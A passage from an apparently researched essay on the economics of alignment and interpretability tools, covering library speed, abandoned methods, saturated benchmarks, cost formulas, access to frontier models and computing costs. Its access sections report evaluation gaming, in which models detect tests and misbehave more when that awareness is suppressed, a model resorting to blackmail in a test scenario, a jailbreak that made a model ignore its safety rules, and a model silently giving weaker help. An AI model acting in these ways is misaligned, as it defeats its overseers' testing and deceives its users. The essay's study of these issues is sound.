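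| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as long |

At that rate, a job that takes vLLM-Lens ten minutes would take TransformerLens about seven and a half hours.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The developers ran it on the computing cluster for which they had tuned vLLM-Lens. They followed the other tools' documentation where it existed and searched for a batch size that would fit in memory, but an expert in one of those tools might have got better performance from it. They also tested an unfinished version of nnsight, a library from the National Deep Inference Fabric, which was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one graphics processor but 1.9 times slower on four. vLLM-Lens also does less than the other tools. At its release it could read and alter only the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, while TransformerLens also gives access to the parts inside each layer.

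Even so, the speed gap is too large for tuning alone to explain, and the redesign of TransformerLens can close only some of it. The redesigned version wraps Hugging Face's code, so it can't run faster than that code, which took eight times as long as vLLM-Lens.

By the end of August, Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring models' internals, had released interp-engine, a fast tool with more features. It also runs on vLLM but offers 34 standard hook points instead of only the residual stream. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a side-by-side demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster, so the advantage evidently depends on the job.

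Neuronpedia changed engines quickly. In January 2026 it was using nnsight for several of its models, and Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that they looked forward to working more closely with nnsight's developers. Seven months later, Neuronpedia was using its own engine for all its production work.

A slow library remains useful to many people. A student learning on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, doesn't need the library to run well at a trillion parameters. But researchers who study the largest open-weight models will move to faster tools first, and they probably belong to the organisations best able to pay for upkeep. A library could therefore keep most of its users and still lose the well-funded ones that P2 requires.

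### Methods that researchers leave behind

A research method can also fall out of favour, and the tools built for it then lose their purpose. This has partly happened to sparse autoencoders, the networks in Gemma Scope that split a model's activity into readable parts.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind the Gemma Scope autoencoders, published disappointing results from using autoencoders to detect harmful requests. Some of the requests were disguised with tricks that were missing from the training examples. The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than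 the probe on the new tricks, and further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's broader shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on more immediate safety problems. Two months later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reported that in a test on artificial data with known features, the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

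Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Its main project used to be fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Some tools have disappeared in the meantime. In September 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire opened a website where visitors could adjust the behaviour of Llama 3 through a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire ended the demo and its programming interface seventeen months later, in February 2026, according to an update at the top of its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire gives no reason, so the closure may be unrelated to the method's loss of prestige.

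Some researchers still use sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team itself found them useful for spotting flaws in its data and said it wasn't giving them up altogether. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope 2, and by January 2026 Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million of its features. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a new variety in *Circuits Updates*. A month later, Neuronpedia reported a surge of contributions to SAELens, the main free library for training and using these networks. Announcements by leading teams therefore don't reliably predict when users will abandon a tool.

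Neuronpedia is a useful record of the fashions because it hosts tools for so many methods. It began as a game in which players explained individual neurons, the smallest units of a model, and then, as Lin noted in *Neuronpedia*, turned into a research tool for sparse autoencoders. The posts in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* show what came next:

| Date | New on the site |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Circuit tracer, which follows the steps of a model's reasoning |
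| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders, which turn internal activity into text |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model holds at its middle layers |
| October 2026 | J++ lens, an improved Jacobian lens |
| November 2026 | 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models |

With the last entry, Neuronpedia returned to neuron tools, where it started. A funder who had written off those tools when the site dropped its game would have been wrong, though this took a long time to become clear.

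Trained artefacts are harder to update than code. Gemma Scope's autoencoders fit Gemma 2 and couldn't be adapted to Gemma 3 with a few edits, so Google DeepMind had to train a new set. With code, developers can limit the damage when a method goes out of fashion by keeping the code for that method separate from more general code. Version 2.0 of TransformerLens, for example, dropped a recently added feature for sparse autoencoders and directed its users to SAELens.

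### Tests that models have beaten

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

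SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real faults in open-source projects, then checks the fixes with automatic tests. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench, the larger collection it comes from, rose from 1.96 percent in 2024 to 74.2 percent by early 2026, although the two scores may come from different versions. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

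Ordinary maintenance could have fixed the second fault, since a programmer can rewrite a test that rejects correct answers. It couldn't undo models' earlier exposure to the problems, and FrontierMath had nothing to repair. In both of those cases somebody has to write new problems, which is closer to building a tool than to maintaining one.

These two examples measure ability, but some tests of alignment may stay useful after every model has passed them. If all current models refuse to help with a poisoning, the test can't rank them, but it would still be important if the next model failed. The software that runs the tests also goes out of date more slowly than the questions, because a framework such as *Inspect* can load new problems as easily as old ones.

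### What a short life costs

The useful lives in these examples run from four years and counting for TransformerLens to fourteen months for a tier of FrontierMath. A simple formula shows what difference that makes. Let B be the cost of building a tool, L its useful life in years, F the fixed upkeep it needs every year, a the number of new architectures a year and s the cost of supporting each one. The tool's yearly cost is then

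B / L + F + a × s

The table compares two hypothetical tools that cost the same to build. For the long-lived tool, "architecture" can mean a new kind of processor or operating system.

| | Long-lived tool | Short-lived tool |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost (B) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Useful life (L) | 15 years | 3 years |
| Building cost per year (B / L) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Fixed upkeep (F) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
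| New architectures a year (a) | 1 | 12 |
| Cost of supporting each (s) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Yearly cost** | **$85,000** | **$220,000** |

A short life makes a small user base more of a problem, because the short-lived tool costs about 2.6 times as much per year. If an hour of a user's time is worth $60, its users together have to save nearly 3,700 hours a year to justify that cost, compared with about 1,400 for the other tool. For the 122 people counted at interpretability organisations, that is 30 hours each instead of 12.

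Adapters can lower s. If supporting an architecture cost $1,000 instead of $5,000, the short-lived tool would need $48,000 less a year. But if the redesign cost $150,000, it would take just over three years to pay for itself, which is longer than the tool was expected to last. The redesign makes sense only if it also extends the tool's life, as it seems to have done for TransformerLens.

Once a tool exists, the money spent on building it is gone, and the choice is between maintaining it and letting it die and building another. Maintaining the short-lived tool costs F + a × s, or $120,000 a year. Building a new one every year for that year's models would cost $300,000 a year, so maintenance is better. If AI agents cut the building cost to $40,000, annual replacement would be $80,000 a year cheaper than maintenance, and the maintainer would be right to stop.

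The agents could reverse this result if they also make upkeep cheaper. If they cut the fixed part to $30,000 and the cost of each architecture to $500, maintenance would cost $36,000 a year and would again be slightly cheaper than replacement. Cheaper building therefore favours replacement only when the cost of building falls faster than the cost of upkeep.

The other possibility is that several groups each build their own replacement. With g groups, private replacement costs g × B, so it beats the upkeep of one shared tool only if

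g × B < F + a × s

Five groups paying $40,000 each would spend $200,000 a year, more than the original $120,000. The building cost per group would have to fall below $24,000 before they were better off without the shared tool.

If groups mostly replace old tools instead of maintaining them, the free-rider problem moves from maintenance to building, since each group still has little reason to make its new tool general enough for the others. This may be an easier problem than the one Eghbal described. People volunteer more readily to write new software than to maintain old software, and a researcher can publish a paper about a new tool.

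### Coding agents and cheap replacements

Small tools have become cheaper to build. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that making an interpretability tool was often a matter of "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They also found that the resulting tools were hard to discover and badly organised, and they opened a public directory to collect them. If people can't find one another's tools, they are likely to build the same thing several times, as in the example of the five groups.

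Upkeep is also getting easier. The TransformerLens project is developing an automated tool that uses Claude to draft the adapter for a new architecture, and its maintainer hopes to automate the whole job eventually. The vLLM-Lens developers found that coding agents could add new hooks fairly easily but struggled to understand how vLLM itself worked.

Human review hasn't sped up in the same way. In vibe coding, a person describes what a program should do and an AI agent writes the code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that industry teams find this works well for internal tools, prototypes and experiments, which would cover a good deal of research code. The teams consider it unsafe for software that customers rely on unless there are extra checks. When asked for a single fix, the agent can rewrite much of a program before anyone has looked at the previous version, and each rewrite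 may duplicate parts or break the connections between them.

Checking that an interpretability tool's numbers are right may be the expensive part of building it. Neuronpedia built interp-engine with AI assistance, then compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models. In doing so, it found and helped to fix several errors in the other tools. A replacement that skips this step may cost only a few dollars to write, but it stops being cheap if somebody publishes a false result with it, so B should include the cost of checking.

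Koren and colleagues worry about the maintainer's reward instead. In their economic model, a developer invests in writing a package, finds out how good it is, and publishes it if the reward will outweigh the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward comes from people who use the package directly, because they read its website, report faults, notice who wrote it and sometimes hire that person. People who use it through an AI agent do none of this. If a share v of all use goes through agents, the reward per user falls to (1 − v) times its old level.

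Agents also make new software cheaper to write, which encourages developers. In the economists' example, v is 70 percent and development costs fall by about 12 percent. That saving would offset a fall of about 11 percent in the reward per user, but the reward falls by 70 percent, and so does the number of published packages.

The creator of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had dropped by about 40 percent since early 2023 and its revenue by close to 80 percent, while more people than ever were using it.

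The size of the effect in the model is much less certain than its direction. The economists had no direct measure of how readily users switch between packages, so they borrowed a figure from research on video games. The model also treats upkeep as part of a single fixed cost of publishing, so it can't show what happens to a package as it ages.

For alignment tools, the result depends on who pays the maintainer. The economists' model includes income that doesn't depend on how people reach the software, such as grants. When 70 percent of use goes through agents and those users contribute nothing, at least 84 percent of developers' reward must come from such sources for them to keep writing as many packages as before. Most open-source projects would struggle to meet that condition, but a maintainer funded entirely by a grant already does. The model's pessimistic prediction therefore doesn't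 directly apply to grant-funded libraries. Their maintainers could still lose bug reports and conversations with users, which are useful even to someone on a salary.

### Ordinary software collapses too

Someone defending the comparison with open source could reply that all software goes out of date. In *Dealing With Software Collapse* (2019), Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at France's national research centre, argues that neglected code stops working because the things it depends on change, as a house falls down in an earthquake. He calls this "software collapse" rather than "rot", the usual term among programmers, because the code itself stays the same.

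*Sustainable software and reproducible research* (Hinsen, 2017) divides scientific software into four layers. From bottom to top, these are operating systems and other general software, scientific libraries such as NumPy, the tools of a particular discipline, and the scripts a researcher writes for one project. A change in any layer can break everything above it. TransformerLens belongs to the third layer and a researcher's notebook to the fourth. Test collections such as Inspect Evals also break when their dependencies change.

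The reply is correct as far as it goes, so the need for constant repair doesn't distinguish alignment tools from ordinary ones. But Hinsen is describing software that people still want. NumPy has to adapt to new computers, yet it can do the same job for its users for decades. Hinsen separates the work of keeping a discipline's tools running from the work of adding new methods to them. Astronomers have to update their software for new computers and telescopes, but they go on studying the same stars. Alignment tools need new methods unusually often because the models they are used to study also keep being replaced.

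Hinsen offers four responses to the danger of collapse: accept that the software will be short-lived and start again when it fails, repair it after each change, make it robust to changes, or build it on stable foundations. The redesign of TransformerLens made it less robust to changes and more dependent on repair. The old version had its own transformer implementation, so changes in Hugging Face's code could affect it less. With the new version, developers no longer have to rebuild each model, but they have to repair the tool when Hugging Face changes something.

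According to AcaWiki's summary, *Dealing With Software Collapse* (Hinsen, 2019) recommends accepting a short life only for throwaway code. Hinsen's example of why science needs more is LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. If someone doubts its data analysis in ten years, they will want to check exactly what the code did. The same could happen with a safety test that a company used to justify releasing a model. But rerunning an old analysis may require only a frozen copy of the tool, its dependencies and the model, which is much less work than keeping the tool up to date. This is a reason to archive tools, but it isn't a defense of P3.

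### Interfaces that outlast the code

A better reply is that a tool's interface, the commands and names that users learn, can stay in use while maintainers replace all the code behind it.

Nanda modelled the core features of TransformerLens on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool from 2021, so the library's basic interface is older than the library itself. The commands for running a model with hooks, or for saving its internal activity, work the same way in version 3.0 as they did before, although the underlying implementation of the model has changed. Researchers who learned these commands in 2023, or who follow tutorials written for earlier versions, can still use them.

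Methods can also have lasting interfaces. The J++ lens came out three months after the Jacobian lens and was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Both lenses use a single linear map at each layer, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, could offer J++ as a direct replacement. A program written for the Jacobian lens can load J++ without other changes.

P3 can therefore hold for an interface even if it fails for each implementation behind it. The formula's three-year life then applies only to the cost of the code, while the time users spent learning the commands, writing tutorials and building on them keeps its value longer. Maintainers who want lasting results have good reason to put more effort into stable names and thorough documentation than into polishing code they expect to replace.

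Keeping an interface stable takes work, however. TransformerLens supports its old hook names through an extra layer of code that also needs upkeep, and its maintainer may remove that layer in version 4.0. Competing tools can also divide researchers among several interfaces, leaving fewer people with a reason to maintain each one. interp-engine came with its own list of standard hook points, and the developers of vLLM-Lens were planning an interface in the style of Garcon.

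## Dependence on access to frontier models

P4 is the premise that anyone with the code can run the tool. This was true of OpenSSL, but an interpretability library also needs a model to study, and the developers of most frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) do not release the parameters. A researcher with enough money can rent the necessary hardware, but a developer can still refuse access to the model.

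### Five levels of access

The most common arrangement is black-box access, in which the researcher sends a prompt and reads the reply. This is enough for most tests run with an evaluation framework such as *Inspect*, but an interpretability library is useless without access to the model's internal activity. Some developers also hide a model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and show only a summary.

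The next level adds extra outputs, mainly token probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next one. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries. With text alone, a researcher would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the researcher can multiply together those of the reply's tokens and get the answer at once. (This works only for one exact wording, and a developer can prevent it by reporting just the few likeliest tokens at each step.)

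Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples the researcher chooses. Researchers use it to test whether a little training would undo a model's refusals or bring out an ability it hadn't shown. A developer can sell fine-tuning as a service without releasing the parameters.

With full access to a model's internals, a researcher can read and change its parameters and the activity inside it. Researchers usually get this access by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

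Employee-like access includes the model and its unfinished versions, internal tools and documents, and conversations with the company's staff. It needn't include everything at the lower levels of access, since a company may not let most of its own employees copy a model's parameters.

| Access | What works | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Evaluation frameworks, most test collections | Tools that need probabilities or internals |
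| Token probabilities | The above, and measures of how likely a reply is | Retraining, interpretability libraries |
| Fine-tuning | Tests of whether training can undo safeguards | Interpretability libraries |
| Full internals | Interpretability libraries, linear probes, sparse autoencoders | Reviews of how the company trains and monitors its models |
| Employee-like | Those reviews, and any tools the company permits | Whatever the company leaves out of the agreement |

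In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager published a report on structured access, which lets outsiders work with a model through a controlled interface without receiving the model itself. From interviews with researchers and a review of published work, they found that poor access often limited research, although the access needed varied greatly by research area. They recommended that developers build interfaces specifically for research. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can reach a model's internals can attack it more effectively, interpret it and fine-tune it. It also argues that auditors should see documentation and training data.

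*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that auditors should have at least black-box access, which carries less risk than stronger forms of access and works on any model design. The paper also claimed that black-box results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice. That claim was reasonable in 2024 but is much harder to defend now, because many models can distinguish tests from real use.

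Ivanov, an online commenter, pointed to an example in one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Apollo Research had tested the model and found no egregious misalignment. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility that it was being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's staff, who had access to the model's internals, suppressed an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Ivanov guessed that Apollo had no access to the internals. If so, Apollo could not have run that experiment, however well maintained its tools were.

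### A perfect library and no model

An interpretability library can be well maintained and still be unusable on the model its users most need to study. Its maintainers could fix every fault within a day, write excellent documentation, and support every published architecture. But if a company is about to release a new frontier model to hundreds of millions of people, and lets the library's users only send the model text and read its replies, they can't use the library to examine the model's internals. Giving the library another million dollars wouldn't help, because the problem is the lack of access to the model.

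The diagnosis could still have been right about this library, whose maintainers may have been exhausted until users started paying them. In that case, the payments ended the neglect but did not meet users' needs in the research they cared about most.

How much this matters depends on what else they use the library for. Let V be what good upkeep would be worth to the users in a year if they could load every model they wanted to study, q the share of that value that comes from models they are allowed to load, and C the cost of the upkeep. The upkeep is worth paying for when

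q × V > C

In the earlier example, V is $300,000 and C is $90,000. If half the value comes from permitted models (q = 0.5), upkeep is worth $150,000, so the diagnosis can hold, but users can't get the other $150,000 by contributing more. If q is only 0.2, upkeep is worth $60,000, which is less than its $90,000 cost, so the diagnosis is wrong too.

The company's own researchers can load the model and might use the free library on it. But large developers tend to write internal tools, as Anthropic did with Garcon, and outsiders would still depend on the company to publish what it found.

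A more promising reply is that better software could make it easier for companies to grant access. A company that refuses for fear that someone will steal its model's parameters might agree to a service that runs researchers' experiments on the company's own computers and returns only the results. Funding such software could therefore increase access indirectly. It would help less when a company worries about competitors seeing the results, and recent agreements suggest that this worry is serious.

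### What the developers currently allow

Outside testers used to work mainly on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has given some of them early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of several risks, including scheming, deception and hacking ability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the final version is insufficient because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which testers cannot learn by prompting a model.

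Access began to widen in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought.

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. The six staff have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

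METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big report, was extensively redacted. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings relied on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves. A report on deception, say, might lose less, because the speed of a company's research is an unusually sensitive subject.

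In November, OpenAI made narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, another organisation that studies AI behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

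NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's 12 September pledge, but he thinks the four partners are credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it.

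Lack of money doesn't explain these limits. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. The field still has no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

The agreements also give access only to certain people at certain organisations. Six METR staff have desks at Anthropic, but that doesn't give a graduate student whose project relies on TransformerLens any access to Claude. Free tools could still be valuable to the people who do get in, if the company lets them bring their own. A team with six weeks on site would lose a sixth of its time if a broken evaluation framework took a week to fix, so for those few users, better-maintained tools make access more useful.

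### Models that change or disappear

A developer can withdraw access to a closed model after researchers have published work that used it. Anyone who wants to check the results needs the same model, and only the developer can supply it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that around a hundred academic papers had used Codex and that other researchers would no longer be able to reproduce the results. After protests, OpenAI kept the model available through a programme for researchers.

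In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help with requests about developing frontier language models, and it didn't tell users when it was doing so. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* questions where frontier model development ends and other AI research begins, since much of alignment research lies close to the border. If someone measured how well Fable 5 could assist with alignment experiments, the hidden safeguard might have affected the result. Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, which would mean more false alarms while it refined them.

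The second problem came from the US government. After Amazon researchers found a prompt that got Fable 5 to ignore its safety rules, on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* dates the return of Fable 5 to 1 July. For two and a half weeks, nobody outside the company could continue an experiment on Fable 5.

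Safeguards can also lead two careful teams to report different scores for the same model. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable 5 with an optional setting that sends refused requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this run scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56 percent. A well-maintained evaluation framework could help by recording which model answered each question. But even a perfect record of the settings won't help a researcher repeat the test if the developer has since changed the model.

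In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This guards against permanent loss and may help future investigators, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to run the stored models.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

Many researchers avoid these problems by studying open-weight models. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, and it stays the same until its owner changes it. Some of these models are now large. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) covers 15 of them, five of which have between 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

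Open-weight models are also fairly close to the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Half a year is a short wait for someone developing a general method, but too long for someone who wants to influence the release of a particular model, since the developer may have replaced it by then.

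For alignment research, an open-weight model's overall ability matters less than whether it shows the behaviour researchers worry about. Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. They found signs of this in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 sometimes recognised the test, but it resorted to blackmail in the fictional scenario about equally often whether or not it mentioned being tested. The team didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models.

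This result is partly encouraging for supporters of open-weight research, because anyone with enough hardware can inspect both models. But a researcher who studied only small models would have missed the behaviour. If the next worrying behaviour also requires a larger or more capable model, it will probably appear first in a closed one.

Size may not be the main cause, though. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured how well open models could tell tests from real conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. If that trend continued, going from 14 billion parameters to a trillion would add about 0.13, less than instruction training added to one of the models. *Representational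 Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) also found no steady growth with size across 11 models. In two of the three families, the internal signal of test awareness rose and fell or weakened as the models got larger.

Test awareness varies widely between models from different developers. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent and GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent on a measure from Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

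If training matters more than size, the case for relying on open-weight models is weaker. Capable open-weight models will continue to be released, but each developer trains its models differently and keeps much of the process secret. A researcher who finds evaluation gaming in GLM-5 therefore has good reason to look for it in Claude but can't conclude that it is there.

Open-weight models are much better for checking methods. The UK institute's team tried Anthropic's technique for suppressing test awareness on GLM-5, using the blackmail story. As a control, they also altered the model with unrelated signals, including one about where books are placed, and these changed the blackmail rate just as much. In the experiment in Anthropic's system card, misbehaviour rose after staff suppressed the model's awareness of tests. That rise may have had less to do with test awareness than it seemed, but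 outsiders could not have run the same check on Claude.

P4 therefore holds, as far as permission goes, for researchers who want to improve a method or understand large models in general. It fails for those who need to know how a particular closed model works, including people trying to decide whether that model is safe to release.

### Closed platforms in ordinary open source

A defender of the analogy could answer that open-source projects have always depended on closed systems too. Independent Twitter apps, for example, worked only as long as Twitter let them use its API. In January 2023 the company cut off several of the most popular, including Tweetbot and Twitterrific, without warning. A week later it changed its rules to ban apps that competed with its own. Both apps were commercial, but an open-source app would have needed the same permission.

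The answer is correct, and it weakens the case for the remedy. A library that depends on a closed model is much more like an app that depends on Twitter than like OpenSSL. Tweetbot, one such app, had paying customers, but their money couldn't keep it running. P4 is also false of such apps, so they are further cases in which paying for upkeep doesn't solve the problem.

Open-source developers have sometimes escaped dependence on a proprietary tool by building a substitute. From 2002, many Linux kernel developers tracked their changes with BitKeeper, a commercial program that its owner let them use for free. The owner ended that arrangement in April 2005. The same month, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, started writing Git, which the project adopted within weeks and most programmers now use. Labour from users, one half of the remedy, had solved a problem of access. Alignment researchers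 can't copy this solution so easily, because a few weeks of programming won't produce a frontier model. Even if they trained one, it would be a different model from the one they needed to examine.

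## Computing costs and hosted services

A researcher who has permission to study a model still needs computers that can run it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes of memory, about fifty times what an ordinary laptop has. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out graphics processors, charges $2.60 an hour for an H200, which has 141 gigabytes. The model needs six H200s, but they usually come in groups of eight, which would cost $20.80 an hour. P4, the premise that anyone with the code can run the tool, therefore holds only for people who have the money as well as permission.

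Interpretability researchers have mostly studied small models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, reviewed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 percent. Much better open-weight models were available by then, and the team suspects that hardware and engineering difficulties kept researchers from using them, although small models are also good enough for many questions.

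Computing costs also affect P1, the premise that sharing a tool costs almost nothing. Economists call a resource rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. Code is non-rival, but an hour on a graphics processor is rival, because an experiment that fills the processor for that hour keeps everyone else off it. The costs of running a hosted service for researchers therefore rise with use, and once its machines are full, the operator must ration access, charge users or buy more machines.

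### A worked example

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. An autoencoder learns from recordings of a model's internal activity, so Goodfire first had to run 3 billion tokens of text, about half of English Wikipedia, through the model and save the activity at one layer for every token. Compressed, the recordings took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, though a token is usually only a few letters long.

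The model needed a node (a single machine) with eight graphics processors. Goodfire modified SGLang, a free program for running models quickly, so that it copied the activity to disk in the background while the model kept working. One node then got through 14,000 tokens a second, so the whole job would take it

3,000,000,000 / 14,000 ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 59.5 hours

Ten nodes would need just under six hours, which agrees with Goodfire's own figure. Eight processors for 59.5 hours and eighty for 5.95 hours both come to 476 processor-hours, or about $1,240 at GMI Cloud's price.

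A company can easily afford that, but the next group with a similar experiment has to pay it again. Write F for the yearly upkeep of the code, n for the number of users, h for the processor-hours each of them uses in a year and k for the price of one. The cost per user is

F / n + k × h

Suppose upkeep is $90,000 a year and every user runs one job of Goodfire's size.

| Users | Upkeep of the code, per user | Upkeep and computing, per user |
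|---|---|---|
| 100 | $900 | $2,138 |
| 1,000 | $90 | $1,328 |
| 100,000 | 90 cents | $1,239 |

More users bring each user's share of the code's cost down to almost nothing, but the total per user can't fall below the $1,238 cost of computing. OpenSSL's developers never had to think about computing costs, since each website ran the library on its own machines. The operators of a hosted service must pay these costs themselves or charge users for them, and 90 cents per user would not cover them.

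Computing capacity is also limited. One node running day and night could finish 147 such jobs a year, so any additional users would have to wait.

### How NDIF shares a model

NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers use the same copy. They write their experiments with its library, nnsight, which extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, a researcher turns up three neurons in a small Llama model, and the model writes "lie" where it would have written "truth". On NDIF, such an experiment goes through five steps:

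1. The researcher describes the change in a few lines of Python on a laptop. nnsight doesn't carry them out yet. It records them as a graph, a list of operations with the points where each one joins the model's own computation.
2. The researcher switches on a remote option, and nnsight sends the graph to NDIF as text.
3. NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already in memory, across several processors if the model is large.
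4. The model runs, and the server performs the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The last step greatly reduces network traffic. Goodfire's recordings filled 33 terabytes, but a researcher who only wants to know how much an answer changed can have the server calculate that and return a single number.

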